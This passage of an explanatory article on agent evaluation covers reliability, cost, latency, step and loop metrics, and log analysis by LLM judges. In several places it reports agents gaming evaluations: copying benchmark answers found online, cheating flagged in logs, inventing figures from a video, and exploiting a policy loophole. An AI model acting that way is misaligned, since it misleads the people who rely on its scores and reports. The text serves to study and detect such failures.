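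Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, and another scaffold might produce a different profile. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue more generally in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that reliability evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested. If a company changes the prompt, the model or a tool, it has to retest whatever the change affects.

### Is consistency worth measuring separately?

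Consistency is sometimes undesirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would get a perfect consistency score but be useless, and an agent that tries different routes may recover better from obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users of the metrics can drop or reweight any that conflict with their goals. That is reasonable, but it means the overall score can't rank agents for every purpose.

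A more serious objection is that reliability will improve without separate effort as agents become more capable, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but point out that current ones are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep replacing easy benchmarks with harder ones. While agents still fail, two with the same success rate can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do.

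The formulas give the objection some support even for agents well short of perfect success. An agent with an 80% success rate can have an outcome consistency as low as 0.36, but at 99% the score can't fall below 0.96. Predictability is also tied to success, since an agent that always states full confidence gets a predictability score equal to its success rate. Some of the measured gain in reliability may therefore come from higher success rates, which makes the small size of the gain more striking.

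Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, say that reliability would stop being a separate concern in high-stakes autonomous work only if agents succeeded 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach those rates. The threshold is a judgment, and it would be lower for a coding assistant whose suggestions a programmer reviews. But a shop whose agent handles 10,000 refunds a day with 99% success would have 100 failures to find and correct daily.

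They also concede that reliability could be improving at a reasonable pace even if success rates are improving faster. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they reject that forecast because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the previous one. On that view, it is fairer to compare proportional changes. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the failure rate on GAIA halved, while the gap between the reliability score and 1 shrank by about a fifth. On τ-bench, the failure rate fell by more than a third and the gap by about a quarter, so reliability lagged by much less than on GAIA.

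## Counting cost and time, 2024 to 2026

A developer can often raise an agent's success rate by letting it retry after a failure. The extra attempts take time and money, which the success rate doesn't measure. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) showed that this omission could badly distort comparisons between coding agents. They retested LDB, Reflexion and LATS, three agents with high published scores on HumanEval's 164 short programming problems. These agents used elaborate methods such as debugging their own code, reflecting on their errors or exploring alternative solutions.

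Kapoor and colleagues compared three agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, with much simpler strategies. In one, called "warming", a program prompts the model for a solution, runs the example tests supplied with the problem and prompts it again if a test fails, up to five times, raising the temperature slightly each time. None of the three agents was significantly more accurate than warming, but LDB and Reflexion cost over 50% more, and LATS cost over 50 times more.

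Kapoor and colleagues concluded that evaluators should control for cost even if they care only about finding better designs, because otherwise they can't tell whether a gain comes from a better method or just more attempts. As an extreme example, they cited the programming system AlphaCode, whose accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. They acknowledged that elaborate methods might be worth the money on tasks harder than HumanEval's.

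### What a run costs

Most providers charge separately for new input tokens, cached input tokens and output tokens. The cost of a run is

Cost = (P_new·x_new + P_cached·x_cached + P_out·y) / 1,000,000

where each P is a price per million tokens, x_new and x_cached are the numbers of new and cached input tokens, and y is the number of output tokens. Some tools, such as paid search services, add their own charges.

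If tokens cost $5 per million, run A of the refund task (8,000 tokens) costs $0.04 and run B (56,000 tokens) costs $0.28. The sevenfold difference would alert a developer to run B's repeated readings but wouldn't reveal the missing identity check.

Run B uses seven times as many tokens for about twice as many tool calls. A gap like this can arise when the scaffold resends the history with every query. The earlier example, in which a first prompt of 1,000 tokens grows by 500 at each step, can be priced at OpenAI's November 2026 rates for GPT-6.2 Astra. These are $8 per million new input tokens and $0.40 per million cached ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

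| Queries in the run | Input tokens sent | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 32,500 | $0.26 | $0.055 |
| 20 | 115,000 | $0.92 | $0.126 |
| 100 | 2,575,000 | $20.60 | $1.41 |

Making ten times as many queries costs 79 times as much without caching and 26 times as much with it. Caching makes long runs affordable, but their cost still grows faster than their length unless the scaffold shortens the history. The calculation leaves out output tokens and the surcharge some providers add for storing text in the cache.

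Real agents also send far more text than they generate. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of test results from a company that benchmarks AI models, records 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens for one run of the company's benchmarks. At the full price of $8 per million, the input would cost about $226,000. At the cached price, which is 98% lower, it would cost about $4,500, less than the $11,000 for the output. The actual bill depends on how much of the input the provider could serve from its cache, so a total token count alone leaves out most of what determines the cost.

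### Cost per success and the cost of failure

Cost per success is the total bill, including failed runs, divided by the number of successes. If a run costs c on average and succeeds with probability s, cost per success is c/s. It treats a failure as wasted money but assumes that the failure does no further harm. If someone has to repair each failure at a cost of r, the expected cost per task is

c + (1 − s)·r.

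Suppose a company is choosing between two agents.

| | Expensive agent | Cheap agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per run | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Success rate | 80% | 50% |
| Cost per success | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Cost per task if each failure costs $3 to repair | $1.00 | $1.60 |

The cheap agent has a lower cost per success, but the expensive one is the better choice once a repair costs more than $1. In customer service, a few minutes of an employee's time would usually cost more than that.

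The company could also use both agents. One simple strategy that Kapoor and colleagues tested, "escalation", starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones when the code fails a test. On 100 tasks, the cheap agent would solve 50 for $10, and the expensive agent would try the other 50 for $20. Even if the expensive agent could have solved every task the cheap one did, only 20 failures would remain, and repairing them would cost $60. The average cost would be $0.90 per task, less than with either agent alone. But escalation depends on detecting each failure before it does damage. Code that fails a test can be thrown away, but a second agent may not be able to recover a refund that the first sent to the wrong customer.

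An agent's cost may also be low because it gives up easily, as GPT-4 did on more than half of WebArena's feasible tasks when its prompt allowed it to stop. If the expensive agent gave up immediately on a random half of its tasks, its cost per run would fall to about $0.20 and its success rate to 40%, but its cost per success would still be $0.50. Neither of these cost figures would reveal the problem, but the cost per task including repairs would double to $2.00.

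### The accuracy-cost frontier

A company that doesn't know its repair costs can still rule out agents that are not on the Pareto frontier. An agent is on the frontier if no alternative is at least as good on both accuracy and cost and better on one of them. Kapoor and colleagues also count mixtures of agents as alternatives. Suppose a third agent costs $0.30 per run and succeeds 60% of the time. Neither agent in the table beats it on both measures, but splitting tasks evenly between them at random would cost an average of $0.25 per task with a 65% success rate, so the third agent is not on the frontier.

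The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* applied this method on a much larger scale, with 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The evaluation cost about $40,000. On average, less than a third of the models tested on a benchmark were on its frontier. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, cost $15 per million input tokens and was on only one of the nine frontiers, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and was on seven.

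An agent can be on the frontier without being good enough to use, because a very cheap model can get there with a low score. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. o4-mini was clearly better value, but it still failed almost three-quarters of the tasks. Some agents on the leaderboard also found a benchmark's answers online, which can produce a high score for little money.

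The widest cost gap that the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* highlights comes from Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites. GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577, about nine times as much. Their accuracy differed by two percentage points. The comparison can help a company choose between the two agents, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the model and how much to the scaffold, since both differ.

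More reasoning often failed to improve accuracy. The researchers ran four models on various benchmarks, each at a lower and a higher reasoning setting. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting produced equal or lower accuracy. Small drops could be due to chance, because scores vary so much between runs, and the higher setting allowed Anthropic's models only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The result is good evidence that extra reasoning doesn't always help, but weaker evidence about current models with larger token budgets.

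The choice between dollars and tokens also changes the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens for three of the eight benchmarks it was tested on, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollars for only one. Dollar figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI, for example, had already cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend publishing token counts beside dollar costs, so readers can recalculate costs at current prices. Token counts alone are a poor substitute because one model's tokens can cost 100 times as much as another's.

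The cost of running a benchmark, even when measured accurately, may not predict the cost of using the system. NovelQA gives a model a whole novel and all the questions about it at once, but a reader would probably ask them one at a time. Kapoor and colleagues found that a system that retrieves only relevant passages was about as accurate as a model that reads the whole novel. Retrieval cost half as much under NovelQA's procedure but less than a twentieth as much when the questions came separately, because the model without retrieval had to process the novel again for each one. Caching would probably narrow that gap today, but an evaluator still has to test the pattern of use that the company expects.

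Developers can lower an agent's cost without changing its model. Kapoor and colleagues used an automatic search to find shorter prompts and fewer worked examples for a question-answering system. This cut the cost per question by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3 70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 questions.

### How a scaffold can raise the bill

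*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolated the scaffold's effect by keeping the model fixed. The researchers tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each release attempted every task twice, using the same copy of a Qwen model running on the researchers' own server.

The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest ones used nearly 668,000. The share of issues resolved averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend. At that average rate, tokens per resolved issue rose from about 1.3 million to 2.2 million. The sample of 50 tasks may have been too small to detect a slight improvement in success, but it was large enough to detect the rise in token use.

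Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the increase to two changes that compound each other. The initial prompt grew by about 8%, and later releases made 18% more queries to the model. These changes probably don't explain all of the 70% increase they observed. Under the formula for resent history, 18% more queries would raise the largest part of the token count by only about 39%. Longer tool outputs may account for some of the rest.

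One update shows how easily a developer could miss such a change. Version 0.1.5, released a day after version 0.1.4, resolved the same 26% of issues but used 52% more tokens. Its changes included rewritten search tools and a new way of presenting tool results to the model. Every change had passed the project's automatic tests, which checked whether the code worked but not how many tokens the agent used. A company that installs updates automatically and pays by the token might not notice the increase until its next bill.

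A higher cost is sometimes justified. Between versions 0.2.3 and 0.3.0, token use more than doubled, but the share of issues resolved rose from 26% to 33%. Whether that improvement is worth the extra tokens depends on the cost of an unresolved issue.

Failures were also expensive in this experiment. Unresolved tasks used an average of 698,000 tokens, compared with 259,000 for resolved ones. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest that the agent got stuck in loops of editing, testing and reading, though harder tasks may simply take more tokens and fail more often. Either way, averaging only the successful runs would have badly underestimated the cost per task. A spending cap limits how much a failed run can cost. SWE-agent's developers, for example, stopped each run at $4.

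### How long a run takes

Latency has several measures because users wait for different things. Time to first token is the time from the request until the model starts to generate text. A reasoning model may first generate reasoning that the user never sees, so Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* also reports the time to the first token of the answer. For Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting, that time is about 232 seconds. This is far too long for a customer in a live chat but unimportant for a report that someone will read the next morning.

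For most agent tasks, completion time matters more. Half of the runs finish within the median time, and 95% finish within the 95th percentile. Suppose a shop's agent handles 100 refunds, of which 90 take 14 seconds, like run A, and 10 take 90 seconds, like run B. The median is 14 seconds and the mean is about 22, but the 95th percentile is 90, which is how long the slowest tenth of customers wait.

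Evaluators should also report the timeout rate (the share of runs that reach the time limit) and the error rate (the share that end because of a technical fault, such as a crashed tool). If they leave those runs out of the latency figures, an agent that often stalls will look fast. Recording the time limit as the latency of a timed-out run is better, but still understates how long the run would have taken.

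Latency is harder to reproduce than token use because it depends on how busy the servers are. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* doesn't report latency because many of its evaluations ran in parallel and could hit providers' rate limits, which might have made the recorded times unrepresentative of normal use. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by dividing the number of output tokens by the model's measured output speed. This makes comparisons between models fairer but leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for its tools, which can be considerable if it runs a large test suite.

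OpenAI used simulated latency to compare its own models on OSWorld 2.0's desktop tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Choosing between these two models therefore involves no trade-off between score and speed.

The fastest agent is often not the cheapest. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, describes a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price. A comparison that combined fast-mode times with standard-mode prices would describe a service that isn't available. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) plots separate frontiers for cost and time, so readers can choose an agent based on whichever constrains them more.

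### Cost per task in late 2026

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began to report cost, time and output tokens per task for its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks. At first it divided the total for all the benchmarks by the number of tasks, but it now uses a weighted average. The table gives its September figures for four models at their highest effort settings.

| Model | Index score | Price per million input / output tokens | Cost per task |
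| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | $10 / $50 | $7.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $10 / $50 | $3.26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | $2 / $10 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | $4 / $20 | $1.99 |

List prices can mislead buyers about how much an agent costs per task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same score and list price, but Fable cost more than twice as much per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported at Astra's launch that Fable generated 78,000 output tokens per task and Astra 27,000, which is probably the main reason. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its tasks cost only about 60% more.

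GPT-6.1 Sol scored within a point of the leaders at less than a quarter of Astra's cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). By mid-November its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, had matched Astra's score at about 15% of the cost. At this pace, a cost comparison can become outdated and mislead buyers within weeks.

The cost of a run may also fall by more than the prices of new input and output. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra for new input and output, but 60% less for cached input, at $0.40 per million tokens instead of $1.00. In the earlier example, the input for a run with 100 queries costs $1.41 at the new prices, 53% less than the $3.03 it would have cost at the old ones.

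Costs per task are comparable only while the tasks stay the same. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the index's benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 53 to 57 with no change to the model. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new index with 65 points, at $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. Its cost per task is several times Fable 5.1's in September, but because the tasks differ, we can't tell from these figures how much more expensive the newer model is to run.

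The index also combines different kinds of scores, so its cost per task can't be converted into a cost per success. It is better suited to comparing settings of one model. Every effort level of GPT-6 Astra was on the September cost frontier, from $0.82 per task at the lowest to $3.26 at the highest, so each increase in effort raised the score. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* had found mixed results from extra effort for the models of 2025, although the index's average over many benchmarks can hide some where extra effort didn't help.

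A buyer may not need the highest setting. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects, Claude Opus 5 cost $17.79 per task at its highest setting and $10.41 two settings lower. Even at the lower setting, it received a higher rating than Claude Fable 5, which cost $22.30.

An agent may also save money by doing less of the work. On GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra's rating was about 45 points lower. Artificial Analysis doesn't show that the shorter runs caused the lower rating. To find out, an evaluator would have to examine which steps Astra left out.

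## Measuring the path through steps, progress and loops, 2024 to 2026

A count of turns shows how long an agent's path was, but not which steps were useful. GPT-6 Astra's shorter runs on GDPval-AA, for example, could reflect better planning or skipped checks. Trajectory-level metrics add detail by comparing a run with a reference path, counting repeated or invalid actions, or recording how close the agent was to its goal after each step.

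### Length, order and repetition

The step ratio compares the number of steps in a run, T, with the number in the shortest known path to the same goal:

step ratio = T_ref / T

SPL applies the same idea to distances. In the refund task, the shortest path that follows the shop's policy consists of the four calls left in run A without its final reading.

Sequence matching compares the agent's actions with those in the reference. An exact match requires the same actions in the same order and no others. An in-order match allows extra actions, and an any-order match also ignores the order.

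Two other measures need no reference path:

invalid-action rate = actions that the environment rejects or can't carry out / all actions

repeat rate = 1 − distinct actions / all actions

| Measure | Run A | Run B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step count | 5 | 11 |
| Step ratio | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/11 = 0.36 |
| Exact match | No | No |
| In-order match | Yes | No |
| Any-order match | Yes | No |
| Invalid-action rate | 0/5 = 0 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
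| Repeat rate | 1 − 4/5 = 0.20 | 1 − 5/11 = 0.55 |

Run A is not an exact match because the agent read the order again after the refund. An any-order match would accept a run that broke the policy by paying the refund before verifying identity. An in-order match would reject that run but, as with recorded demonstrations, would also reject some valid sequences.

The repeat rate depends on what counts as the same action. *AgentQuest* (Gioacchini, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing and debugging agents, divides the number of repeats by T − 1, since the first action can't be a repeat. This gives 0.25 for run A and 0.60 for run B. It also counts an action as a repeat if its text is similar enough to an earlier action's. With a similarity threshold of 0.9, `get_order(418)` would count as a repeat of `get_order(419)`, and the correct refund as a repeat of the rejected one,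 which would raise run B's rate to 0.80. A loose threshold suits search queries, where a small change in wording may add nothing, but not order numbers.

### Detecting a loop

The repeat rate counts run A's useful second reading of the order as waste. A loop detector can avoid this mistake by checking whether anything has changed since the last identical call. After each step, it would do the following:

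1. Compare the tool's name and arguments with those of the last few calls, ignoring details such as timestamps.
2. If it finds the same call, compare the state of the environment at the two calls, and count a repeat only if nothing relevant has changed.
3. Check whether the run is switching back and forth between the same few states.
4. Count the steps since the agent last reached a new subgoal or found new information, and flag the run when the count passes a limit.

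Under these rules, run A has no repeats, because the refund changed order 418 between the two readings. Run B has five repeats, because only the last of its extra readings came after the refund. Its repeat rate falls to 5/11, or 0.45.

The check for alternating states catches loops in which every action changes something. An agent may open a menu, close it and open it again, so the page is never the same two turns in a row. The engineering blog drewstone describes a test that stores a hash (a short code computed from the page's contents) for each turn. If h(t) is the hash at turn t, the agent is alternating between two states when

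h(t) = h(t−2) = h(t−4) and h(t−1) = h(t−3).

Some agent software now includes detectors that can stop a run. The *agent stuck detector* page in the documentation for OpenHands, a coding agent, lists the patterns that trigger its detector, including the same result from the same action four times, an error from the same action three times, and alternation between two actions for six cycles. The detector would probably have flagged run B at the fourth reading of order 418, before the agent requested any refund. But it also compares the model's written reasoning for each action, so an agent that words its reasoning differently each time might go undetected. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection*, a similar feature for developers, also checks for repeated text and malformed calls, but developers have to turn it on.

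Any threshold for repeated actions is a compromise, because some repeated readings are justified, and an agent that opens forty different pages may never repeat an action and still get nowhere. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that uses LLM judges to assess both single steps and the whole run. In one example, an agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video and eventually made them up. The judges of single steps caught a malformed call and the invented answer, but only the assessment of the whole run caught the agent's failure to change its approach after repeated errors. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which developed the framework, but any evaluator can miss this kind of failure if it judges only single steps, because a repeated call can look reasonable on its own.

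### Excess steps on a desktop

A step ratio needs a reference path, which can take a lot of work to produce. For *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), two computer science students worked out the fewest steps a person would need for each of OSWorld's 369 desktop tasks. They checked each other's paths and confirmed that each one passed the benchmark's grader. They mostly left out scripts, which ordinary users wouldn't write, so an agent that writes one can finish in fewer steps than the reference path.

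Abhyankar and colleagues then scored published runs by 16 agents with a weighted efficiency score:

WES = [(1/n) Σ rᵢ · t_human,i / t_agent,i] × (1 − t_fail / S)

For each of n tasks, rᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the fraction is the step ratio. The last factor penalises long failures. In it, t_fail is the average length of the agent's failed runs and S is the agent's step limit.

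The best agent, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, completed 41.4% of the tasks but had a WES of 15.6%. The score fell to 9.6% when the reference counted all the actions a person could take from a single screenshot as one step. Abhyankar and colleagues concluded that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. But those figures are the success rate divided by WES, so they include the penalty for failed runs. If Agent S2's failed runs used half of its step limit on average, for instance, a WES of 15.6% would mean an average step ratio of 0.75 on the tasks it completed, so those runs would be only about a third longer than the reference.

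Because of the penalty, an agent can also rank above one that most users would prefer. One GPT-4o agent, limited to 15 steps, completed 10.9% of the tasks and had a WES of 8.5%. Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 completed 34.5% but had a WES of 6.6%.

Extra steps matter partly because later ones are slower. Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2 and another agent, GTA1, on 39 tasks and found that late steps could take three times as long as early ones because the prompt contained more history. Step counts are a poor substitute for time when the scaffolds differ. To create a restricted user account, Agent S2 took 50 steps and GTA1 took 54, but GTA1 needed almost twice as long because it generates several plans at each step and uses another model call to choose between them.

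Abhyankar and colleagues detected loops by looking for consecutive steps that were alike in at least two of four respects: the written plan, the action text, the screen position (within 50 pixels) and the screenshot. They didn't require exact matches because two attempts at the same click rarely have identical coordinates or screenshots. In GTA1's failed runs of more than 50 steps, 66% of the steps belonged to loops in which the agent kept clicking in the wrong place. On a task to make Bing the default search engine, it wasted 72 of its 100 steps this way, and a single loop cost $8.47 and took 27 minutes.

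These agents are now well out of date. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a newer benchmark of computer-use speed, notes that several models have reportedly scored above humans on OSWorld-Verified. But the number of steps still depends on how many actions an agent combines into one turn. *OSWorld 2.0* found that taking more turns didn't raise completion, and that agents that batched their actions got the best results for a given number of turns. An evaluator who compares step counts therefore has to say whether five clicks in one turn count as one step or five.

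### Progress, repetition and failure

Plotting progress against repetition can show when a run stalled. Gioacchini and colleagues did this for a GPT-4 agent on four kinds of puzzle, with 15 attempts at each and a limit of 60 steps. They gave partial credit for milestones, as AgentBoard does, but in some of their puzzles progress can fall if the agent moves away from the goal.

One puzzle was Mastermind, in which the player guesses a four-digit code from hints. In its first 22 steps, the agent got about 55% of the digits into place and rarely repeated a guess. Then it started repeating guesses and made no further progress. After Gioacchini and colleagues modified the agent, it stopped repeating guesses and its success rate rose from 47% to 60%. That is nine wins in 15 games instead of seven, so the gain could easily be luck, and the plot is more useful for finding the fault.

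In riddles that the agent solved by asking yes/no questions, 81% of its actions counted as repeats, partly because small variations on an earlier question helped it find the answer. In ALFWorld, a household game, the agent seldom repeated itself but ran out of steps. Doubling the step limit gave it one more success in 15. A developer who saw only the failures could not have told whether an agent needed more steps or a different approach.

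Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, examined 120 runs by three bug-fixing agents, with 2,822 steps in total. They labelled how each thought, action and result related to the next. All three agents repeated themselves more in failed runs:

| Agent | Actions that repeat the previous one, successful runs | Failed runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RepairAgent | 5.3% | 11.3% |
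| OpenHands | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0% | 7.3% |

RepairAgent's failed runs were also longer, averaging 40 steps compared with 22 for successful ones. However, 40 is its step limit, so this mostly shows that failed runs continue until they reach the limit. AutoCodeRover's successful and failed runs had similar average lengths.

Bouzenia and Pradel also counted sequences of four action types, which can reveal loops even when the details of the actions differ. RepairAgent's failed runs often contained several proposed fixes in a row, while its successful runs alternated fixes with reading or explaining the code. Some faults involve no repetition, such as when a result has little or no effect on the next action. This was true of 6.5% of results in RepairAgent's failed runs and 0.9% in its successful runs.

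The sample contained only about ten successful runs per agent, and Bouzenia and Pradel caution that these are correlations. A difficult bug could make an agent both repeat itself and fail. In that case, a loop detector would save money but would not fix more bugs.

### Similar scores, different paths

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebSTEP, a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten simulated websites. Each site records clicks and typing as meaningful steps, such as opening an item or applying a filter, and tracks which facts the agent has seen. Every task has exactly one correct item. Many have distractors that look the same as the correct item in a list of results but differ on a detail page, for example in the seller's name.

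Chung and colleagues tested six agents. The three small agents had nearly equal success rates. The table compares them with the best large agent.

| Agent | Success rate | Found the right item | Succeeded after finding it | Relevant facts seen | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 76.4% | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 79.5% | 28.3 |
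| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 80.3% | 35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 96.3% | 14.3 |

UI-TARS was better than GUI-Owl at finding the right item but worse at completing the task afterwards, so a developer would want to improve different skills in each agent. The gap in completion is less certain, because only the runs that found the item count towards it.

Step count doesn't show whether an agent's path was short because it navigated well or because it skipped the detail pages. Fara's runs were little more than half as long as UI-TARS's at almost the same success rate, but Fara saw fewer of the relevant facts than any other agent and tended to act before it had gathered enough information. Claude's runs were shorter still, yet it saw nearly all the facts.

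To find where runs went wrong, Chung and colleagues compared successful and failed runs on the same task and located the last state they shared. After that state, the failed run might choose a wrong branch, act too early or carry on after it should have finished. For every agent, the most common wrong branch was opening the wrong item. When agents acted too early, they had usually skipped opening an item or moving to another page.

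This method needs websites that record their state precisely for an evaluator, which live websites don't do. Chung and colleagues also used a shortest path for each task to see which skills an agent failed to use. They acknowledge that other valid paths exist.

### Testing the cause of a failure

A missed checkpoint shows where progress stopped, but the cause may lie earlier. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, using long security tasks on simulated networks. In the main task, an agent has to find a value, complete 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then use the value again. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of 15 runs. In nine of the ten failed runs it never found the value, so forgetting it cannot explain those failures.

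In the logs, the agent appeared to keep trying to log in to one service when it should have been exploring others. Shao and colleagues tested this explanation on 92 versions of the task with 8 intermediate actions. They ran each version once with a hint about which services used which protocol, and once with an uninformative message of the same length. After they excluded five pairs with technical faults, the agent found the value in 83 of 87 runs with the hint and 57 of 87 without it. This comparison is much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between repetition and failure would be.

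The result did not carry over to a newer model. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint reduced the number of runs that found the value from 90 of 91 to 72 of 91, so a developer who kept the hint would have made the new agent worse. The newer model also completed only 36% of the runs in which it found the value, compared with 98% for the older one. The experiment doesn't explain these later failures.

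Checkpoints can also show that a benchmark isn't testing what its designers intended. Shao and colleagues designed another task to compare how agents respond when a result is still ambiguous after a retry. In 20 runs, no agent both retried and got a second ambiguous result, so the success rates couldn't be used to make that comparison.

### Should graders judge the path?

Using the path to diagnose faults is less controversial than using it to decide whether a run passes. Anthropic's January 2026 guide generally favours grading what the agent produces, because agents find unexpected routes. It describes how Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result. An airline might not welcome that solution, but the case shows how easily a fixed idea of the right answer can miss alternatives. Google's *The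 Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks. It recommends asking, perhaps with an LLM judge, whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

The word "safely" shows why an evaluator can't ignore the path, but the evaluator can check constraints on it without prescribing an exact sequence of calls. The four necessary calls in the refund task can come in 24 orders, although some would be impractical. An exact match accepts only one of them. A rule that the identity check must come before the refund accepts 12 and also allows extra calls, so run A passes and run B fails. Anthropic's refund test requires the identity check but doesn't specify when it must happen, so an evaluator would have to add the ordering rule.

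This answers the objection for rules that the agent must follow on every route. It works less well for efficiency, because no policy limits how many times an agent may read an order. If each call takes one turn, run B fails a ten-turn limit, but removing two redundant reads would bring it under the limit. Reporting step counts and repeat rates beside the success rate therefore makes more sense than building them into the pass mark.

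### How rewarding short paths can discourage checks

A developer who chooses or trains agents by step ratio may end up with agents that don't check their work. In Run A, the agent's last step was to read the order again after the refund, which lowered its step ratio from 1 to 0.80.

Suppose that a fraction q of refunds fail without an error message. An agent that stops after four calls succeeds in the other 1 − q of cases. If its score is its success rate multiplied by its step ratio, it scores 1 − q. An agent that always reads the order again takes five calls when the refund works. When the refund fails, it needs seven calls, because it has to issue the refund and check it a second time. If the second attempt always works, this agent never fails, and its score is

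(1 − q) · 4/5 + q · 4/7.

The agent that checks scores higher only if q, the share of refunds that fail, is above about 26%. If 5% fail, the agent that checks scores 0.79 and pays every customer, while the agent that doesn't check scores 0.95 and leaves one customer in twenty without a refund.

The evaluator can correct this by adding the final reading to the reference path, for a total of five calls, and capping the step ratio at 1. If 5% of refunds fail, the agent that checks now scores 0.99 and the other still scores 0.95. The agent that checks scores higher however rarely refunds fail.

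## Reading logs to find where scores mislead, 2025 to 2026

Code can count an agent's steps or detect repeated calls, but it can't easily detect that an agent copied an answer from the internet or failed because the answer key was wrong. Someone has to read the logs to find such cases. A large evaluation produces thousands of logs, so evaluators have started using LLM judges to do most of the reading, while people check a sample.

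Kirgis and colleagues call this practice log analysis and describe three kinds of problem it can uncover. First, a score may not reflect what the agent can do, because the agent took a shortcut or the grader made a mistake. They call this a threat to internal validity. Second, a score may be accurate but a poor guide to how useful the agent is in practice, which is a threat to external validity. Third, an agent with a good score may have done something that would be dangerous outside a test.

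### How log analysis works

An evaluator needs a specific question, because "did the agent cheat?" leaves the judge to decide what counts as cheating. After reading some logs, the evaluator writes a rubric that defines when a label applies. For example, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* defines a tool-use failure for web agents as at least two failed attempts in a row at the same navigation action, with no change of approach.

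The LLM judge then applies the rubric to every log. It needs the agent's full instructions and often more context. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, a guide from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes judges that mistook legitimate solutions to security puzzles for cheating. The judges became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solutions for comparison.

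People check the judge's labels, preferably on logs that weren't used to write the rubric. Precision is the share of flagged logs that people confirm, and recall is the share of true cases that the judge flags. If 10 of 1,000 logs contain cheating, and a judge flags nine of them but also 5% of the honest runs, it flags about 59 logs and its precision is only 15%. That precision is good enough for finding the cheating, because a person can read 59 logs, but reporting the judge's raw count would put the rate of cheating at 5.9% instead of 1%. CAISI found it useful to start with judges that flag too much, tighten the rubric after human review, and combine the verdicts of several models.

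The last step is to relate the labels to the results. If nearly all the cheating happened in runs that failed, it did little to inflate the score. To see whether a behavior is associated with success, the evaluator can divide the success rate of labeled runs by that of unlabeled runs. This risk ratio can mislead when tasks differ in difficulty, as in an invented example where the label marks runs in which the agent checked its work.

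| Tasks | Passed, with a check | Passed, without a check |
| --- | --- | --- |
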